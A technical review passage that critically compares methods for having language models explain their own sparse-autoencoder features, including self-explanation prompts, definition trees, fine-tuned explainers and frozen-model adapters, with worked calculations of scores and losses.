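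The graders also had a conflict of interest, since they were assessing their own method. Hiding the source of each description would have been difficult, because a dictionary definition looks different from one of Neuronpedia's labels. The last row of the table also suggests that a self-explanation counted as correct if any of the top three was right, which would give self-explanation three attempts and the label only one.

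### From the disputed features to all of them

The sample contains only disagreements, so the 68 correct self-explanations in the forgiving grading don't mean the method is 68% accurate. Overall accuracy also depends on the 51% of features where Llama 70B found agreement, which nobody graded. Self-explanation would be right for about 84% of the features that passed the filter (51 + 0.68 × 49) if all the matching descriptions were correct, and for about 33% if they were all wrong.

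The gap between the methods is easier to estimate because features whose self-explanation and label really match don't favor either method: both descriptions are right or both are wrong. Under the forgiving grading, self-explanation leads by 24 correct descriptions per 100 disputed features, or about 12 per 100 of all features that passed the filter. Under the strict grading, the labels lead by half a description per 100.

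This estimate assumes that the judge was right whenever it found a match, but its record on mismatches is poor. Both descriptions were correct for 35 of the 100 supposed disagreements under the forgiving standard and 39 under the strict one. Some of these may be real disagreements, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that two descriptions can both pass their tests and still refer to different aspects of a feature. But a definition of "compile" and a label that names the word clearly refer to the same thing.

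Language models have similar trouble with partial matches in a related task. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) had several models rate how strongly a text expresses a described concept, and compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B agreed with GPT-4o on 89% of the texts that did not express the concept, 93% of those that clearly did, and 32% of those that partly did. If Llama 70B was as unreliable about partly matching descriptions, many of its verdicts on self-explanations would have been close to arbitrary.

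### Labels by GPT-3.5 from a few examples

While grading, Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that many of the labels seemed to reflect only a few of the strongest activations. The people who made the labels later confirmed this. They had used a simplified procedure and GPT-3.5, already a weak model in 2024. According to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, labels of this type come from a modified version of OpenAI's method for neurons, which gives the explainer model a list of tokens and their activations.

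GPT-3.5's label for feature 337 in the same SAE, "famous individuals named Jennifer", shows how such labels can go wrong. Neuronpedia lists the ten tokens that the feature promotes most, and all are forms of "Jennifer" or "Jen", with no sign of fame. Perhaps the few texts GPT-3.5 received were about celebrities. Even the name may be too narrow, since Neuronpedia gives the feature's activation density as 0.346%. If that is a share of tokens, the feature is active on about one token in 290, far more often than the name Jennifer appears in ordinary text.

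Replacing GPT-3.5 with a newer model doesn't always settle what a feature means. Neuronpedia has labels from three models for feature 3553 of the same SAE. The labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo are about place names, while the label from GPT-4o mini is about discussions of economic agreements. A self-explanation about towns would match the first two labels but not the third. For two other features, on credit ratings and on small and medium-sized businesses, the labels from different models are very similar.

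Paulo and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts reduce detection accuracy, using an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the median accuracy for labels made in different ways.

| How the label was made | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 70B, 40 examples from the whole range of activations | 0.74 |
| Llama 70B, top examples only | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B, 10 examples | 0.71 |
| Llama 8B instead of Llama 70B | 0.70 |
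| Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 70B | 0.75 |
| A human instead of Llama 70B | 0.74 |
| Random label | 0.51 |

Each shortcut lowers detection accuracy by two to four points, out of the 23 that separate a good label from a random one. Neuronpedia's labels combined several shortcuts and were probably based on fewer than ten examples, so they may have lost more. Even a few points could easily change which side wins under the strict grading, where the results were close.

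### Different errors, and a fairer test

Kharlapenko and colleagues concluded that their method was effective and comparable with Neuronpedia's labels, though they added that the comparison was not fully fair because of GPT-3.5. They were not confident that anyone should use self-explanation instead of example-based labels, but they saw advantages where activating texts are unavailable or a larger model is too expensive. In their discussion of the grading they went further and suggested that self-explanation may be at least as accurate as the labels, "if not more so", but only the forgiving grading gives any reason to think it is more accurate.

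They also pointed out that the two methods make different errors, so reading both descriptions may be worthwhile. In the strict grading, the label was correct for 60 features and the self-explanation for 59, but at least one was correct for 80. This overstates the benefit, because a sample of disagreements contains many features for which only one description is right. If a second description helps with 20 in 100 disputed features, it helps with about 10 in 100 of all the features that passed the filter. A reader with two conflicting descriptions still has to find out which is right.

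EleutherAI proposed a similar approach in July 2024, a few days before Kharlapenko and colleagues published their results. Researchers could start with self-explanations, look for disagreements with example-based labels, and investigate the disputed features with automated agents that run further experiments. This would find suspect labels with little compute, whether or not self-explanation is the better method.

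To find out which method is better, a researcher would need a random sample of all features, including those the self-similarity filter removes. The labels should come from a strong model given examples from the whole range of activations. Each method should produce one description per feature, or the same number of candidates, from which the researcher chooses without consulting the test texts. A judge could then score each description by how well it predicts the feature's activations on new texts. As a baseline, the judge would also score descriptions of other features against the same activations.

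A label's score depends heavily on the test texts. Paulo and colleagues score each label on ten active texts from each tenth of the activation range and 100 inactive ones. Labels written from the top examples are less accurate on weakly active texts, and testing only on strong activations would leave this out of the score. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive texts rarely resemble the active ones. For feature 11866, they might be about football or cooking, and a judge could reject them just as easily whether the label was the word "compile" or a definition of it. To distinguish the two labels, the test would have to include inactive sentences about collecting and assembling things. EleutherAI suggested creating such cases by replacing the activating word with synonyms that don't activate the feature.

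Paulo and colleagues also recommend fuzzing, a variant of detection in which certain tokens in each text are marked and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. Of the scores they tested, fuzzing had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.69. Even so, detection and fuzzing both test only what activates a feature. A fair test should also measure the feature's effect on the output, for instance with the faithfulness score of Puri and colleagues. They change the feature's activation by various factors and record what share of the model's continuations expresses the described concept. With R₀ as the share when the feature is switched off and R as the highest share at any factor,

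faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If the share rises from 10% to 55%, the score is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

Kharlapenko and colleagues had an automatic scoring pipeline that used Llama 3 70B, but they recalled that it was too slow to score several explanations per feature. Scoring several need not be expensive. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimate for detection scoring, it would cost about $190 to score the label and three self-explanations for each of 8,192 features, or about $1,600 with all 32 self-explanations.

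## Features for word forms, grammar, relations and abstract ideas

A method's average score hides differences between kinds of feature. A question about meaning suits a feature for "cute" or "mission", because a definition describes it naturally. But a spelling has no definition, and a feature that marks a relation between two words may have no word to define.

### The "Char" feature and a prompt that asks for repetition

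Feature 14054, which fires on words that begin with "Char", was hard to identify from Gemma's answers even with the original prompt, before Nguyen's experiments with shorter ones. The answers included "a give or gift", which Kharlapenko and colleagues trace to "charity", and a definition about something beautiful, pleasant or charming. Both roughly fit words that begin with "Char", but Kharlapenko and colleagues concede that it is practically impossible to work out the real feature from them.

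Asking for a definition causes most of the problem, because the model has to choose one word to define. Charity, charm, charter and Charles share only their first letters, so each choice leads to an unrelated definition. A user who sees contradictory definitions then can't tell whether the injection scale is too low or the feature represents a spelling.

Labels based on example texts have an advantage here because the letters are visible in the texts. For a similar feature in a different model (number 7947 at layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B), Neuronpedia's label describes words related to "char" and its variations. But the label also mentions types of characters, which may not be part of what the feature represents.

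To identify the token itself, Kharlapenko and colleagues changed the question to `Repeat "X" four times exactly as it is written.` They started the model's reply with a numbered list that had "X" on the first three lines and an opening quotation mark on the fourth, so the model only had to copy what X represents. This worked "to some extent" for "Char", and they also show repetitions for features that stand for "phone", "inf" and the Spanish language. They show only repetitions for the Spanish feature, which makes sense because an English definition of a Spanish word would hide that the word is Spanish.

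The team tried to get more than one token from the repeat prompt by injecting the vector at three placeholders in a row, but this did not work well. A single token is also ambiguous. For example, "char" could be a prefix, a fish or a programming data type. The two prompts complement each other, so it is worth running both.

The repeat prompt won't work for every feature that the definition prompt fails on. Self-similarity, the cosine between the feature and the residual stream where the answer begins, is usually a little higher with the repeat prompt, but its curve often looks much the same for both. A feature that leaves little trace at that position with one prompt probably leaves little with the other.

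Nguyen's prompt made from activating texts had worked for "compile", and it also produced "Char" at every scale. The definitions that followed were worse. Some gave "charismatic" or "charitable", and one mentioned the Catholic Church, probably because the texts were about a prison ministry and a Catholic renewal movement.

### Opposites, repeated words and pairs of names

Kharlapenko and colleagues also list some more complex features from layer 12 of Gemma 2B and conclude that their method can explain abstract features. Five of the listed features are relational: opposites (12017), a repeated word (5373), a pair of names (5324), a romantic pair of a woman and a man (8361), and connected entities, as in an analogy (330).

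Such features are likely to be hard to explain. A transformer processes text from left to right, so a feature for pairs can activate only once the second member has appeared. During injection, the feature's direction is injected at an X that isn't the second member of any pair. At best, the explanation will be a word or phrase that names the relation. English has "opposite", but no common word for the second name in a pair of names.

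The published evidence for these features is a set of chosen examples. The comparison with Neuronpedia's labels covered only layer 6, so it gives no success rate for layer 12, where all five features come from. For three of the five, Kharlapenko and colleagues show some lower-scoring explanations as well as the top three. This suggests the composite measure did not always rank the most informative explanations first, which is a problem for a user who doesn't already know what the feature means.

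In the comments under the post by Kharlapenko and colleagues, Nguyen reported trying to replicate the results and finding that many of the complex features did not seem correct. Injecting the opposites feature produced references to the People's Republic of China, both in Nguyen's attempt and in the notebook the team had released. Nguyen suspected a mix-up, having found it "oddly hard" to match the right model, layer and feature number. This is plausible because a feature number identifies a feature only within one SAE. With the wrong SAE, number 12017 would be an unrelated direction, and an answer about China might even describe it correctly. The failed replication therefore doesn't refute the original claim about opposites, but the claim still lacks independent support.

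Two of the other features, the repeated word and the pair of names, were among the three that Nguyen found clearer when injected at an earlier layer. Nguyen also guessed that complex features "mostly (70–80%)" work, compared with more than 90% for features that stand for a word. The figure for complex features is hard to reconcile with the remark that many of the listed ones failed.

Nobody reports a control for the prompt, either. The original prompt contains X twice and repeats the phrase "the meaning of the word", so an answer about repetition could come from the prompt rather than the feature. A simple check would be to inject a few hundred unrelated features and count how many answers mention repetition or a relationship between two people. If many did, such answers would be weak evidence about features 5373 and 5324.

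### Telling when an explanation has failed

Both prompts fail on some features, so users need a warning when this happens. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that their filter for low self-similarity catches many failures, and they give an example of each kind of mistake the filter makes.

The filter wrongly rejects feature 2060 at layer 12, which they describe as a reference from "the first" to "the second". Its self-similarity is low, although both prompts capture some of its meaning. The filter wrongly passes feature 8912, the "Sara" and "trace" feature, on which the repeat prompt also fails. High self-similarity shows that the feature's direction reached the position where the answer begins. The model may still be unable to put that direction into words, and a direction shared by a name and an unrelated noun has no obvious definition.

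The false alarm matters particularly for relational features such as feature 2060. One example isn't enough to tell whether others also have low self-similarity, but if they do, the filter would discard them before anybody read their explanations.

Setting the threshold is awkward as well. Average self-similarity differs between layers, so each SAE, and each layer at which one measures the similarity, needs its own value. Kharlapenko and colleagues do offer a rule of thumb, which is that a score above roughly 0.01 generally indicates success. This is a very low bar. Gemma 2B's residual stream has 2,048 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size has a standard deviation of

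1/√2048 ≈ 0.022

A random direction would therefore score above 0.01 about a third of the time, even before taking the maximum over 32 scales. Residual streams are not random vectors, so the real rate of false passes could be quite different, but a score just above 0.01 is still weak evidence.

Failures of the repeat prompt are easier to spot. In most failures, the model outputs a blank or the word "repeat", presumably copied from the instruction. In a complete failure, it does this at most scales and outputs disconnected tokens at the rest. This check needs no threshold, but it suits features that stand for a token. A feature about opposites may give the model nothing to repeat, even if the definition is good.

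### Definition trees and token lists

In October 2024, mwatkins (2024), in *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, adapted the method of the "semantic void" experiments on GPT-J to SAE features in Gemma 2B. The model receives the beginning of a sentence about the typical definition of a "ghost token", a little-used token whose embedding the experimenter has overwritten with

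e = c + 3.8 · w/‖w‖

Here c is the average of all token embeddings and w is the feature's vector. Real Gemma 2B embeddings lie roughly 3.8 from the average, so the factor of 3.8 places the ghost token about as far from it as a real token's embedding. Without the added c, the model produced no useful definitions.

The program follows the five most probable tokens at each step, instead of sampling one answer, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. Suppose "a" has a probability of 0.4, "mental" after it 0.1, and "picture" after that 0.05. The branch has a probability of 0.002 and stays in the tree because it is above the cutoff of 0.00063 used in the published examples. If the next word has a probability of 0.2, the product drops to 0.0004 and the branch ends. A tree can hold several incompatible definitions at once, which should help with a feature like "Char".

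The clearest success was feature 121 at layer 12, which fires on the general notion of mental images and insights rather than on particular words. mwatkins counts its tree as a "striking success". Feature 17 at layer 6 fires on references to short statements or brief remarks. Its tree had only limited relevance, and changing the settings did not improve it. The commenter eggsyntax, however, thought this tree was "pretty successful" because the top results were about short stories and speeches. The other results resembled the generic definitions about groups of people that GPT-J gave for points far from any token.

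Both trees used the encoder vector, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues inject the decoder direction. According to mwatkins, the two usually work equally well once the scale is adjusted, though some features are easier with one than the other. Feature 121 shows that a feature can get a sensible definition without standing for a word, but two features chosen as illustrations can't establish that abstract features are easy to define.

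For spellings, a cruder tool from the same post works better. It doesn't run the model at all, but ranks the vocabulary by

(cosine distance from the feature)^m / (cosine distance from the average embedding)

with the smallest values first. The division is necessary because the tokens nearest to the average embedding are close to every vector and would otherwise top every list. With m = 1, a token at distance 0.6 from the feature and 0.3 from the average gets a value of 2. A token at distances 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.78 and ranks higher, although it is slightly further from the feature.

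Tokens that contain "de" dominate the lists for a layer 0 feature that fires on those letters. A layer 10 feature for years gave "years", "decades" and "historic", but surprisingly no numbers. As eggsyntax suggested, this may be because a number such as 94 activates the feature only where the context makes it a year, and a list of single tokens has no context. In reply, mwatkins agreed that losing context was a serious drawback, but added that a list easily captures a feature that fires on any variant of the word "age", while a tree of definitions, though relevant, is arguably confusing. The larger suggestion was to classify features first, since some are token-specific and others depend on context in various ways.

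### Word forms in trained explainers

Training can change what a model answers. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B to name its own features, using a prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" instead of asking for the meaning of a word. In some cases, the self-explanation gives the word and the label from example texts gives the broader meaning, which is the reverse of the "compile" case.

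| Strongest activations | Neuronpedia's label | Self-explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "forever", in varied contexts | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
| "gu" at the start of words such as "guarana" and "gucci" | Gu followed by letters or syllables | gu- prefix |
| "lively", said of debates, music and places | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |
| "sometimes", in varied positions | introduces contingencies | sometimes |
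| "mere" before a noun phrase | just a basic descriptor | mere followed by a qualifier |
| "utmost", before various abstract nouns | utmost care, respect, or seriousness | utmost importance |

The "gu-" answer is the most striking when compared with the "Char" one. Given only a direction, the model correctly described the feature as a spelling. The label was also correct. So a decoder direction can contain enough information to identify a word form, and the untrained method's failure on "Char" doesn't show that the information is missing.

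Two of the answers are less accurate than they look. The feature that the model explained as "lively atmosphere", which Meng and colleagues present as a semantic abstraction, always activates most strongly on the word "lively", whatever it describes, so "lively" alone would have been a better answer. "Utmost importance" is also too specific, because the nouns that follow "utmost" in the examples include "respect", "precision" and "care". In both cases the model seems to have completed a familiar phrase, much as an untrained model adds general knowledge to a vector's content.

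Meng and colleagues selected these cases by hand. All of them involve a particular word, word beginning or set phrase, and none involves a relation such as opposites.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, partly on whether texts written from a description activate the feature. This training should favour descriptions that name exact trigger words, and the paper's examples fit this. For two neighbouring features in Llama, the explainer gives the verbs "has" and "have", while Neuronpedia's label for the "has" feature mentions only possession or ownership. GPT-5 labelled another feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it at all. The explainer described the same feature as film titles with the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles activated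 it more than four times as strongly as any text in Neuronpedia's records. This is only one feature, but it shows that labels based on example texts can also get grammar wrong.

### Results by layer

Reference agreement falls with depth for the models trained by Meng and colleagues, although depth may not reliably separate features for words from features for ideas. The table gives the percentages for Gemma 3 models of three sizes, each trained on 12,000 features and tested on 1,000 others from the same SAE.

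| Approximate depth | 1B model | 4B model | 27B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 19.6 (layer 7) | 32.9 (layer 9) | 48.1 (layer 16) |
| Half | 18.7 (layer 13) | 29.4 (layer 17) | 39.4 (layer 31) |
| Two thirds | 8.9 (layer 17) | 21.9 (layer 22) | 40.3 (layer 40) |
| 85% | 3.9 (layer 22) | 11.2 (layer 29) | 24.5 (layer 53) |

Meng and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the small rise between layers 31 and 40 of the largest model may be noise, but the overall decline is much too large to be noise.

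The decline could come from having fewer layers left to process the direction, so it doesn't show that abstract features are harder to describe. Meng and colleagues inject each direction at its own layer and train only the layers after it. In the 27B model, 45 layers remain after layer 16 and eight remain after layer 53. In the 1B model, three remain after layer 22. The model has to use these layers to turn the direction into a phrase, and the words it generates can draw on the injected vector only through them. Meng and colleagues say the trend is consistent with the amount of computation left.

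He and colleagues avoid this problem by always injecting after the second layer, whichever layer the feature comes from. They tested their explainer on features from five layers of Gemma 2 9B, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its depth. Its generation, input and output scores all peaked at 30% and dipped at 50%. The input score then recovered and stayed above 80% at the last two depths, while the output score, which concerns the feature's effect on the model's writing, kept falling, to its lowest at 90% depth.

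The input score recovers, which suggests that late features are not especially hard to describe when the model has nearly all its layers to work with. The test isn't clean, though, because the model has to interpret a late-layer direction in an early layer, and the two teams used different models, training methods and scores.

The late fall in the output score has no settled explanation. He and colleagues conclude that it becomes harder to map a feature's influence on the final predictions. One reason may be that they reward their explainer for descriptions that activate the feature, which does little to encourage descriptions of the feature's effects. The split that Liu and Deng found between the two sides of a feature is an unlikely cause, because they found it in Llama but not in Gemma 2.

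The dip in the middle layers probably comes more from the SAEs. It also appears in Gemma 2 27B, where the explainer's input score drops from 83% at layer 10 to 51% at layer 22. The score for Neuronpedia's default labels, which involve no injection, drops from 67% to 38% between the same layers. The explainer for layer 22 also had half as many features in its first stage of training, but that can't explain why the labels' score fell.

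The training sets of Meng and colleagues support this. They kept only features with a coherent pattern of activations and a label that fit it. In all three Gemma 3 models, the SAE at half depth was the only one of the four that didn't supply 24,000 such features for training. When they inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model by hand, they found no coherent pattern in 155. By contrast, the deepest SAEs of the 1B and 4B models supplied 48,000 good features each, though agreement was lowest at those layers. A labeller could evidently describe those features from texts, so the small number of remaining layers is a more likely explanation for the low agreement than the features themselves.

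The features do not get steadily more abstract with depth. In the examples He and colleagues give for Gemma 2 27B, a layer 10 feature fires on the word "Further," at the start of a sentence, and a layer 22 feature fires on reassurance that a medical condition is normal. At layer 34, the deepest of the three layers they tested, one feature fires on references to a sense of humour and another on the names of particular Java classes.

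## A small learned correction to the vector in frozen Llama models

Meng et al. and He et al. fine-tuned the models that write their descriptions, so the model describing the features is an altered copy of the model that has them. Pepper, McKenzie et al. (2026) keep the model frozen and instead train an adapter, a small function f that changes a feature's direction before it enters the prompt. They train it on pairs of directions and example-based labels, which interpretability researchers already produce in large numbers.

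They freeze the model for two reasons. If a model has any special access to its own representations, freezing it is the surest way to preserve that access, because the interpreter and the subject are then the same model. A small adapter also has fewer ways to learn descriptions that sound plausible but are unrelated to the vector.

### Training through a frozen model

During training, the placeholder in "What is the meaning of X?" holds f(h), where h is the feature's decoder direction with its length set to 1. After the prompt comes the feature's existing label, as tokens t₁ to t_T, with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn token at the end. The model writes nothing at this stage. It only assigns a probability to each token of the label, and the loss in its usual form is

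L = −(1/T) Σ log p(tₖ | prompt with f(h), t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

An optimiser calculates how each parameter of f affects L through all the layers of the model, and adjusts those parameters while the model's own weights stay fixed. The target includes the closing quotation mark, so a trained adapter also gets the model to stop after one description.

The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B come from Llama Scope, a public collection, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire released one SAE for layer 19 of the 8B model and another for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. In Goodfire's SAEs, about 91 features are active per token for the 8B model and 121 for the 70B model. Training an adapter took four to six hours on one A100 GPU for the 8B model and nine to fifteen hours on three A100s for the 70B model.

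### From one trained number to 16.8 million

Pepper and colleagues compared several forms of f on Llama Scope features. Validation loss is the loss on features the adapter did not see in training.

| Form | f(h) | Trained numbers | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | h | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only | αh | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Rank 64 only | UVh + b | 528,000 | 1.646 |
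| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | αh + UVh + b | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full rank | Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

If these are per-token averages in natural logarithms, the model assigns each token of a label a typical probability of 0.8% with the identity and 17% with the scalar affine adapter.

The scalar affine form multiplies the vector by one number α and adds a bias vector b with 4,096 entries. With α = 5 and b = (1, −2), the adapter turns the toy direction from earlier, (0.6, 0.8), into (3 + 1, 4 − 2) = (4, 2), and turns a second direction, (1, 0), into (6, −2). The difference between the outputs is five times the difference between the inputs for any two features, so the adapter can't treat any feature as a special case.

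In the rank 64 forms, the matrix V computes 64 numbers from h, and U turns them into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The full-rank form replaces all of this with one unrestricted matrix W, which can stretch and rotate each direction differently.

Learning a single scale for all features barely lowers the loss. That fits the finding that each feature needs its own scale, but the loss would probably barely drop even if one scale suited them all. Llama answers the prompt with dictionary definitions, while the labels are worded like notes on a feature. The loss measures how well Llama predicts the label's exact words, so it can stay high even when Llama's definition is correct.

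### What the bias vector adds

The bias accounts for most of the improvement, even though it is the same for every feature and so can't carry information about any particular one. The loss falls by 3.215 from the identity to the best adapter. The learned scale accounts for 0.291 of this drop and the bias for another 2.756, or 86% of the total, which is presumably the source of the "about 85%" that Pepper and colleagues report.

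Injecting a zero vector shows what the bias does by itself, because f(0) = b. With the adapter trained on Llama Scope's labels, the model wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With the one trained on Goodfire's labels for the same model, it wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". The prompt contained no feature to describe, but each answer reads like a typical label from the adapter's training set. The bias works like a standing instruction about what kind of answer to give, and a better-worded prompt might have some of the same effect.

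Pepper and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate style from content. They converted Goodfire's labels to capital letters, trained a scalar affine adapter on them, and generated descriptions of 1,000 features at each of six scales. The last column shows feature 41101, which represents event-handling code. Without training, Llama had defined it as a hill, a device and a formal meeting.

| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Generation score | What the model wrote about feature 41101 (paraphrased) |
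| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% | The assistant is explaining a new concept or feature |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% | The assistant is explaining how to process input |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% | Event handling and callbacks |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% | Event handling and callbacks |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% | A function called when something happens |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% | The preposition "on" or "at" |

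The scale s multiplies the direction before the adapter does, so the vector αsh + b enters the prompt. Suppose α is 5 and b has length 10. At s = 0.5, the feature's part has length 2.5, a quarter of the bias, and the model writes a generic label in capitals. At s = 5.5, the feature's part has length 27.5, so the bias hardly matters and the model goes back to defining a word. The best descriptions come from scales in between, where the sum contains enough of both the feature and the bias.

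An adapter can make failures harder to notice. When the scale is too low, the label comes almost entirely from the bias but still looks sensible and has the right style, such as the one about the assistant explaining a new concept. Without an adapter, a bad scale often produces a definition as odd as the small hill. The argument that small adapters are less likely to produce ungrounded descriptions is therefore only partly right, because the scalar affine form can produce a convincing label without a feature, even though it can't memorise features.

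The 85% is also a share of the loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more accurate descriptions. For example, if a ten-token label begins with "The assistant is" and the bias raises the probability of each of those three tokens from 1% to 90%, the average loss per token drops by 1.35 without the model learning anything about the feature.

Pepper and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B and an SAE of 131,000 features, scoring 1,000 features held out of training. The results show how much the two measures can differ.

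| Adapter for Gemma 2 9B | Validation loss | Generation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | 1.879 | 32.8% |
| Full rank | 1.986 | 37.0% |
| Scalar affine | 2.008 | 38.9% |

The ranking by generation score is the exact reverse of the ranking by loss. Pepper and colleagues say only that the scale with the lowest loss often doesn't have the highest generation score. They suggest that future work train directly on description quality.

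### Why the full-rank adapter overfits

The full-rank adapter reached a loss of 0.64 on the Llama Scope features it was trained on and 1.743 on new ones, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 53% and about 17%. The adapter had learned a lot about its training labels that did not help with other features.

A matrix with enough free entries can store answers. In two dimensions, W can send (1, 0) to any point and (0, 1) to any other. In 4,096 dimensions, it can do the same for 4,096 independent directions. SAE directions spread over nearly the whole space, so W can give many of them an output that fits only their own label, including its odd wording and mistakes. It can't do this perfectly for all of the tens of thousands of features, but Pepper and colleagues conjecture that the result is essentially a lookup table.

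They also tested whether the full-rank adapter overfits on SAE features because each feature in their data has only one label. Each of the Wikipedia contrast vectors, on which the adapter does not overfit, has about 17. When they added five paraphrases to each Goodfire label and retrained the adapter, it still overfitted, with its lowest validation loss about a third of the way through the first pass over the data. The better explanation is that the contrast vectors vary mostly along about 200 dimensions, which leaves W much less room to treat each one separately.

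Stopping training early doesn't make the full-rank form competitive. After one pass over the Llama Scope data, its validation loss was 1.691, already worse than the 1.661 of the scalar affine adapter with rank 64 added. That adapter kept improving until the third pass.

The term αh matters most when the rank is low. At rank 4, adding it lowered the validation loss from 2.00 to 1.69. Without αh, a rank 4 matrix passes on only four numbers about a feature, so two features that agree on those four look identical to the model. Because αh is a scaled copy of the feature's vector, it passes on all 4,096 numbers.

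How many parameters an adapter can use without overfitting also depends on the amount of data. For a Gemma SAE with 16,000 features, the scalar affine adapter had the lowest validation loss, and every added rank increased the loss. For the SAE with 131,000 features, rank 64 was best. The scalar affine adapter needs less data. When Pepper and colleagues trained it on larger and larger subsets of the Goodfire features, the gains became small after 20,000 to 30,000 features.

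### How many scales work

For each of 3,243 Llama Scope features, Pepper and colleagues counted how many of six scales gave an accurate description. They called a description accurate if at least one of ten texts written from it activated the feature. The trained adapter here is the scalar affine one with rank 64 added. They mark the counts as approximate.

| Scales with an accurate description | Features, untrained | Features, trained |
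| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,661 | 1,018 |
| One | 436 | 257 |
| Two | 264 | 207 |
| Three | 212 | 200 |
| Four | 185 | 266 |
| Five | 195 | 391 |
| All six | 290 | 904 |

The adapter raises the share of features with an accurate description at all six scales from 9% to 28%. A user who picked one of the scales at random would get an accurate description for 26% of features without the adapter and 50% with it.

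Part of this gain comes from features that the untrained method couldn't describe at any scale. Among the features with at least one accurate description, the average number of working scales rises from 3.2 to 4.4, but the scale still matters for most features.

The count favours both methods in two ways. One hit in ten is an easy threshold to meet, especially for a feature that is active on a lot of ordinary text. The six scales are also the best consecutive six of the twelve in the grid for that method and data set, so a user who tried all twelve would find more that fail.

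Pepper and colleagues found that even after training the adapter, 31% of the features had no accurate description at any of the six scales. This result is less favourable than their summary for ICML, a machine learning conference, where they write that the adapter "fixes" the problem of explanations that sound sensible but are made up.

### Adapters against example-based labels

For the main comparison, every method supplies six candidates per feature. The untrained method and the adapters generate one at each of six scales. The example-based labels have two versions. The first repeats the same label six times, and the second adds five paraphrases by a language model to the original label. The final scores come from rescoring the best candidate for each feature with a new random seed.

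| Descriptions | Llama Scope 8B, generation | Llama Scope 8B, detection F1 | Goodfire 8B, generation | Goodfire 70B, generation | Goodfire 70B, detection F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 30.1% | 0.577 | 36.4% | 48.1% | 0.538 |
| Label, repeated | 36.6% | 0.722 | 50.8% | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Label and five paraphrases | 41.1% | 0.712 | 56.1% | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Trained adapter | 47.6% | 0.722 | 59.2% | 69.7% | 0.760 |

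The last row combines scores from different adapters. In the 70B model, the scalar affine adapter with a low-rank addition has the highest generation score, and the plain scalar affine adapter has the highest detection score. Both of these adapters beat the paraphrases on both scores.

Without training, the 70B model scores 1.9 points below the repeated label on generation, which is within the margin of error. The untrained method had six different attempts and the label had only one, so this small gap doesn't mean they are equally good. On detection, the untrained method scored far below the label even with six attempts, at 0.538 against 0.673.

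The paraphrases add no information about the feature, yet choosing among them raises the label's generation score from 50.0% to 60.4%. So about half of the adapter's 19.7-point lead over the repeated label could come from having candidates to choose from. The remaining 9.3 points are better evidence for the adapter, but the comparison still slightly favors it, because descriptions from six scales can differ in substance, while paraphrases of a wrong label are all wrong. Six labels written independently, each from a different sample of activating texts, would be a stronger baseline.

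The case for adapters is weaker in the 8B model, where the best adapter only ties with the repeated label on detection for Llama Scope features. In Gemma 2 9B, the best adapter's generation score of 38.9% is about the same as the 39.1% for paraphrased labels. In all three models, however, an adapter improves on the untrained method.

The adapter that scored 47.6% on Llama Scope was trained on Goodfire's labels, without any Llama Scope labels. Pepper and colleagues suggest that Goodfire's labels are of higher quality or suit instruction-tuned models better. The scoring method may also contribute. To compute the generation score, the same Llama model receives a description and writes very short user-assistant conversations that exhibit it. Many of Goodfire's labels describe what an assistant is doing, which is easy to turn into a conversation.

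One adapter can also work across layers. Pepper and colleagues trained a single scalar affine adapter on Llama Scope features from all 32 layers of the 8B model, without telling it which layer a feature came from, and compared it with 32 adapters each trained on one layer. Under a simpler scoring procedure, which gives higher numbers, the shared adapter scored 65.7%, the specialised ones 64.7% and the untrained method 41.0%. This gives some support to the idea that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer, an assumption that injection at layer 0 depends on. Pepper and colleagues also mention a less interesting explanation: the bias may account for most of the improvement by acting as a standing instruction that suits every layer.

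LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by adding small low-rank matrices to its weights, scored 62.3% at rank 4 on the Goodfire 8B features, compared with 59.2% for the adapter. The adapter thus gets most of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the model.

### Choosing among six candidates

The scores above are for a description chosen from six candidates using the feature's real activations. To get descriptions of the same quality, a user must also write texts from all six candidates and run them through the model and the SAE. The adapter trained on capitals scored 42.8% at its best single scale and 60.7% after selection among six scales, which suggests how much selection matters. An adapter trained on ordinary labels scored 61.8% after selection, so training on capitals does not explain the low single-scale score. The repeated label, for which selection makes no difference,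 scores about 50% on both Goodfire SAEs. A user who fixed one scale for all features and checked nothing might therefore do better with the original labels, at least by this measure.

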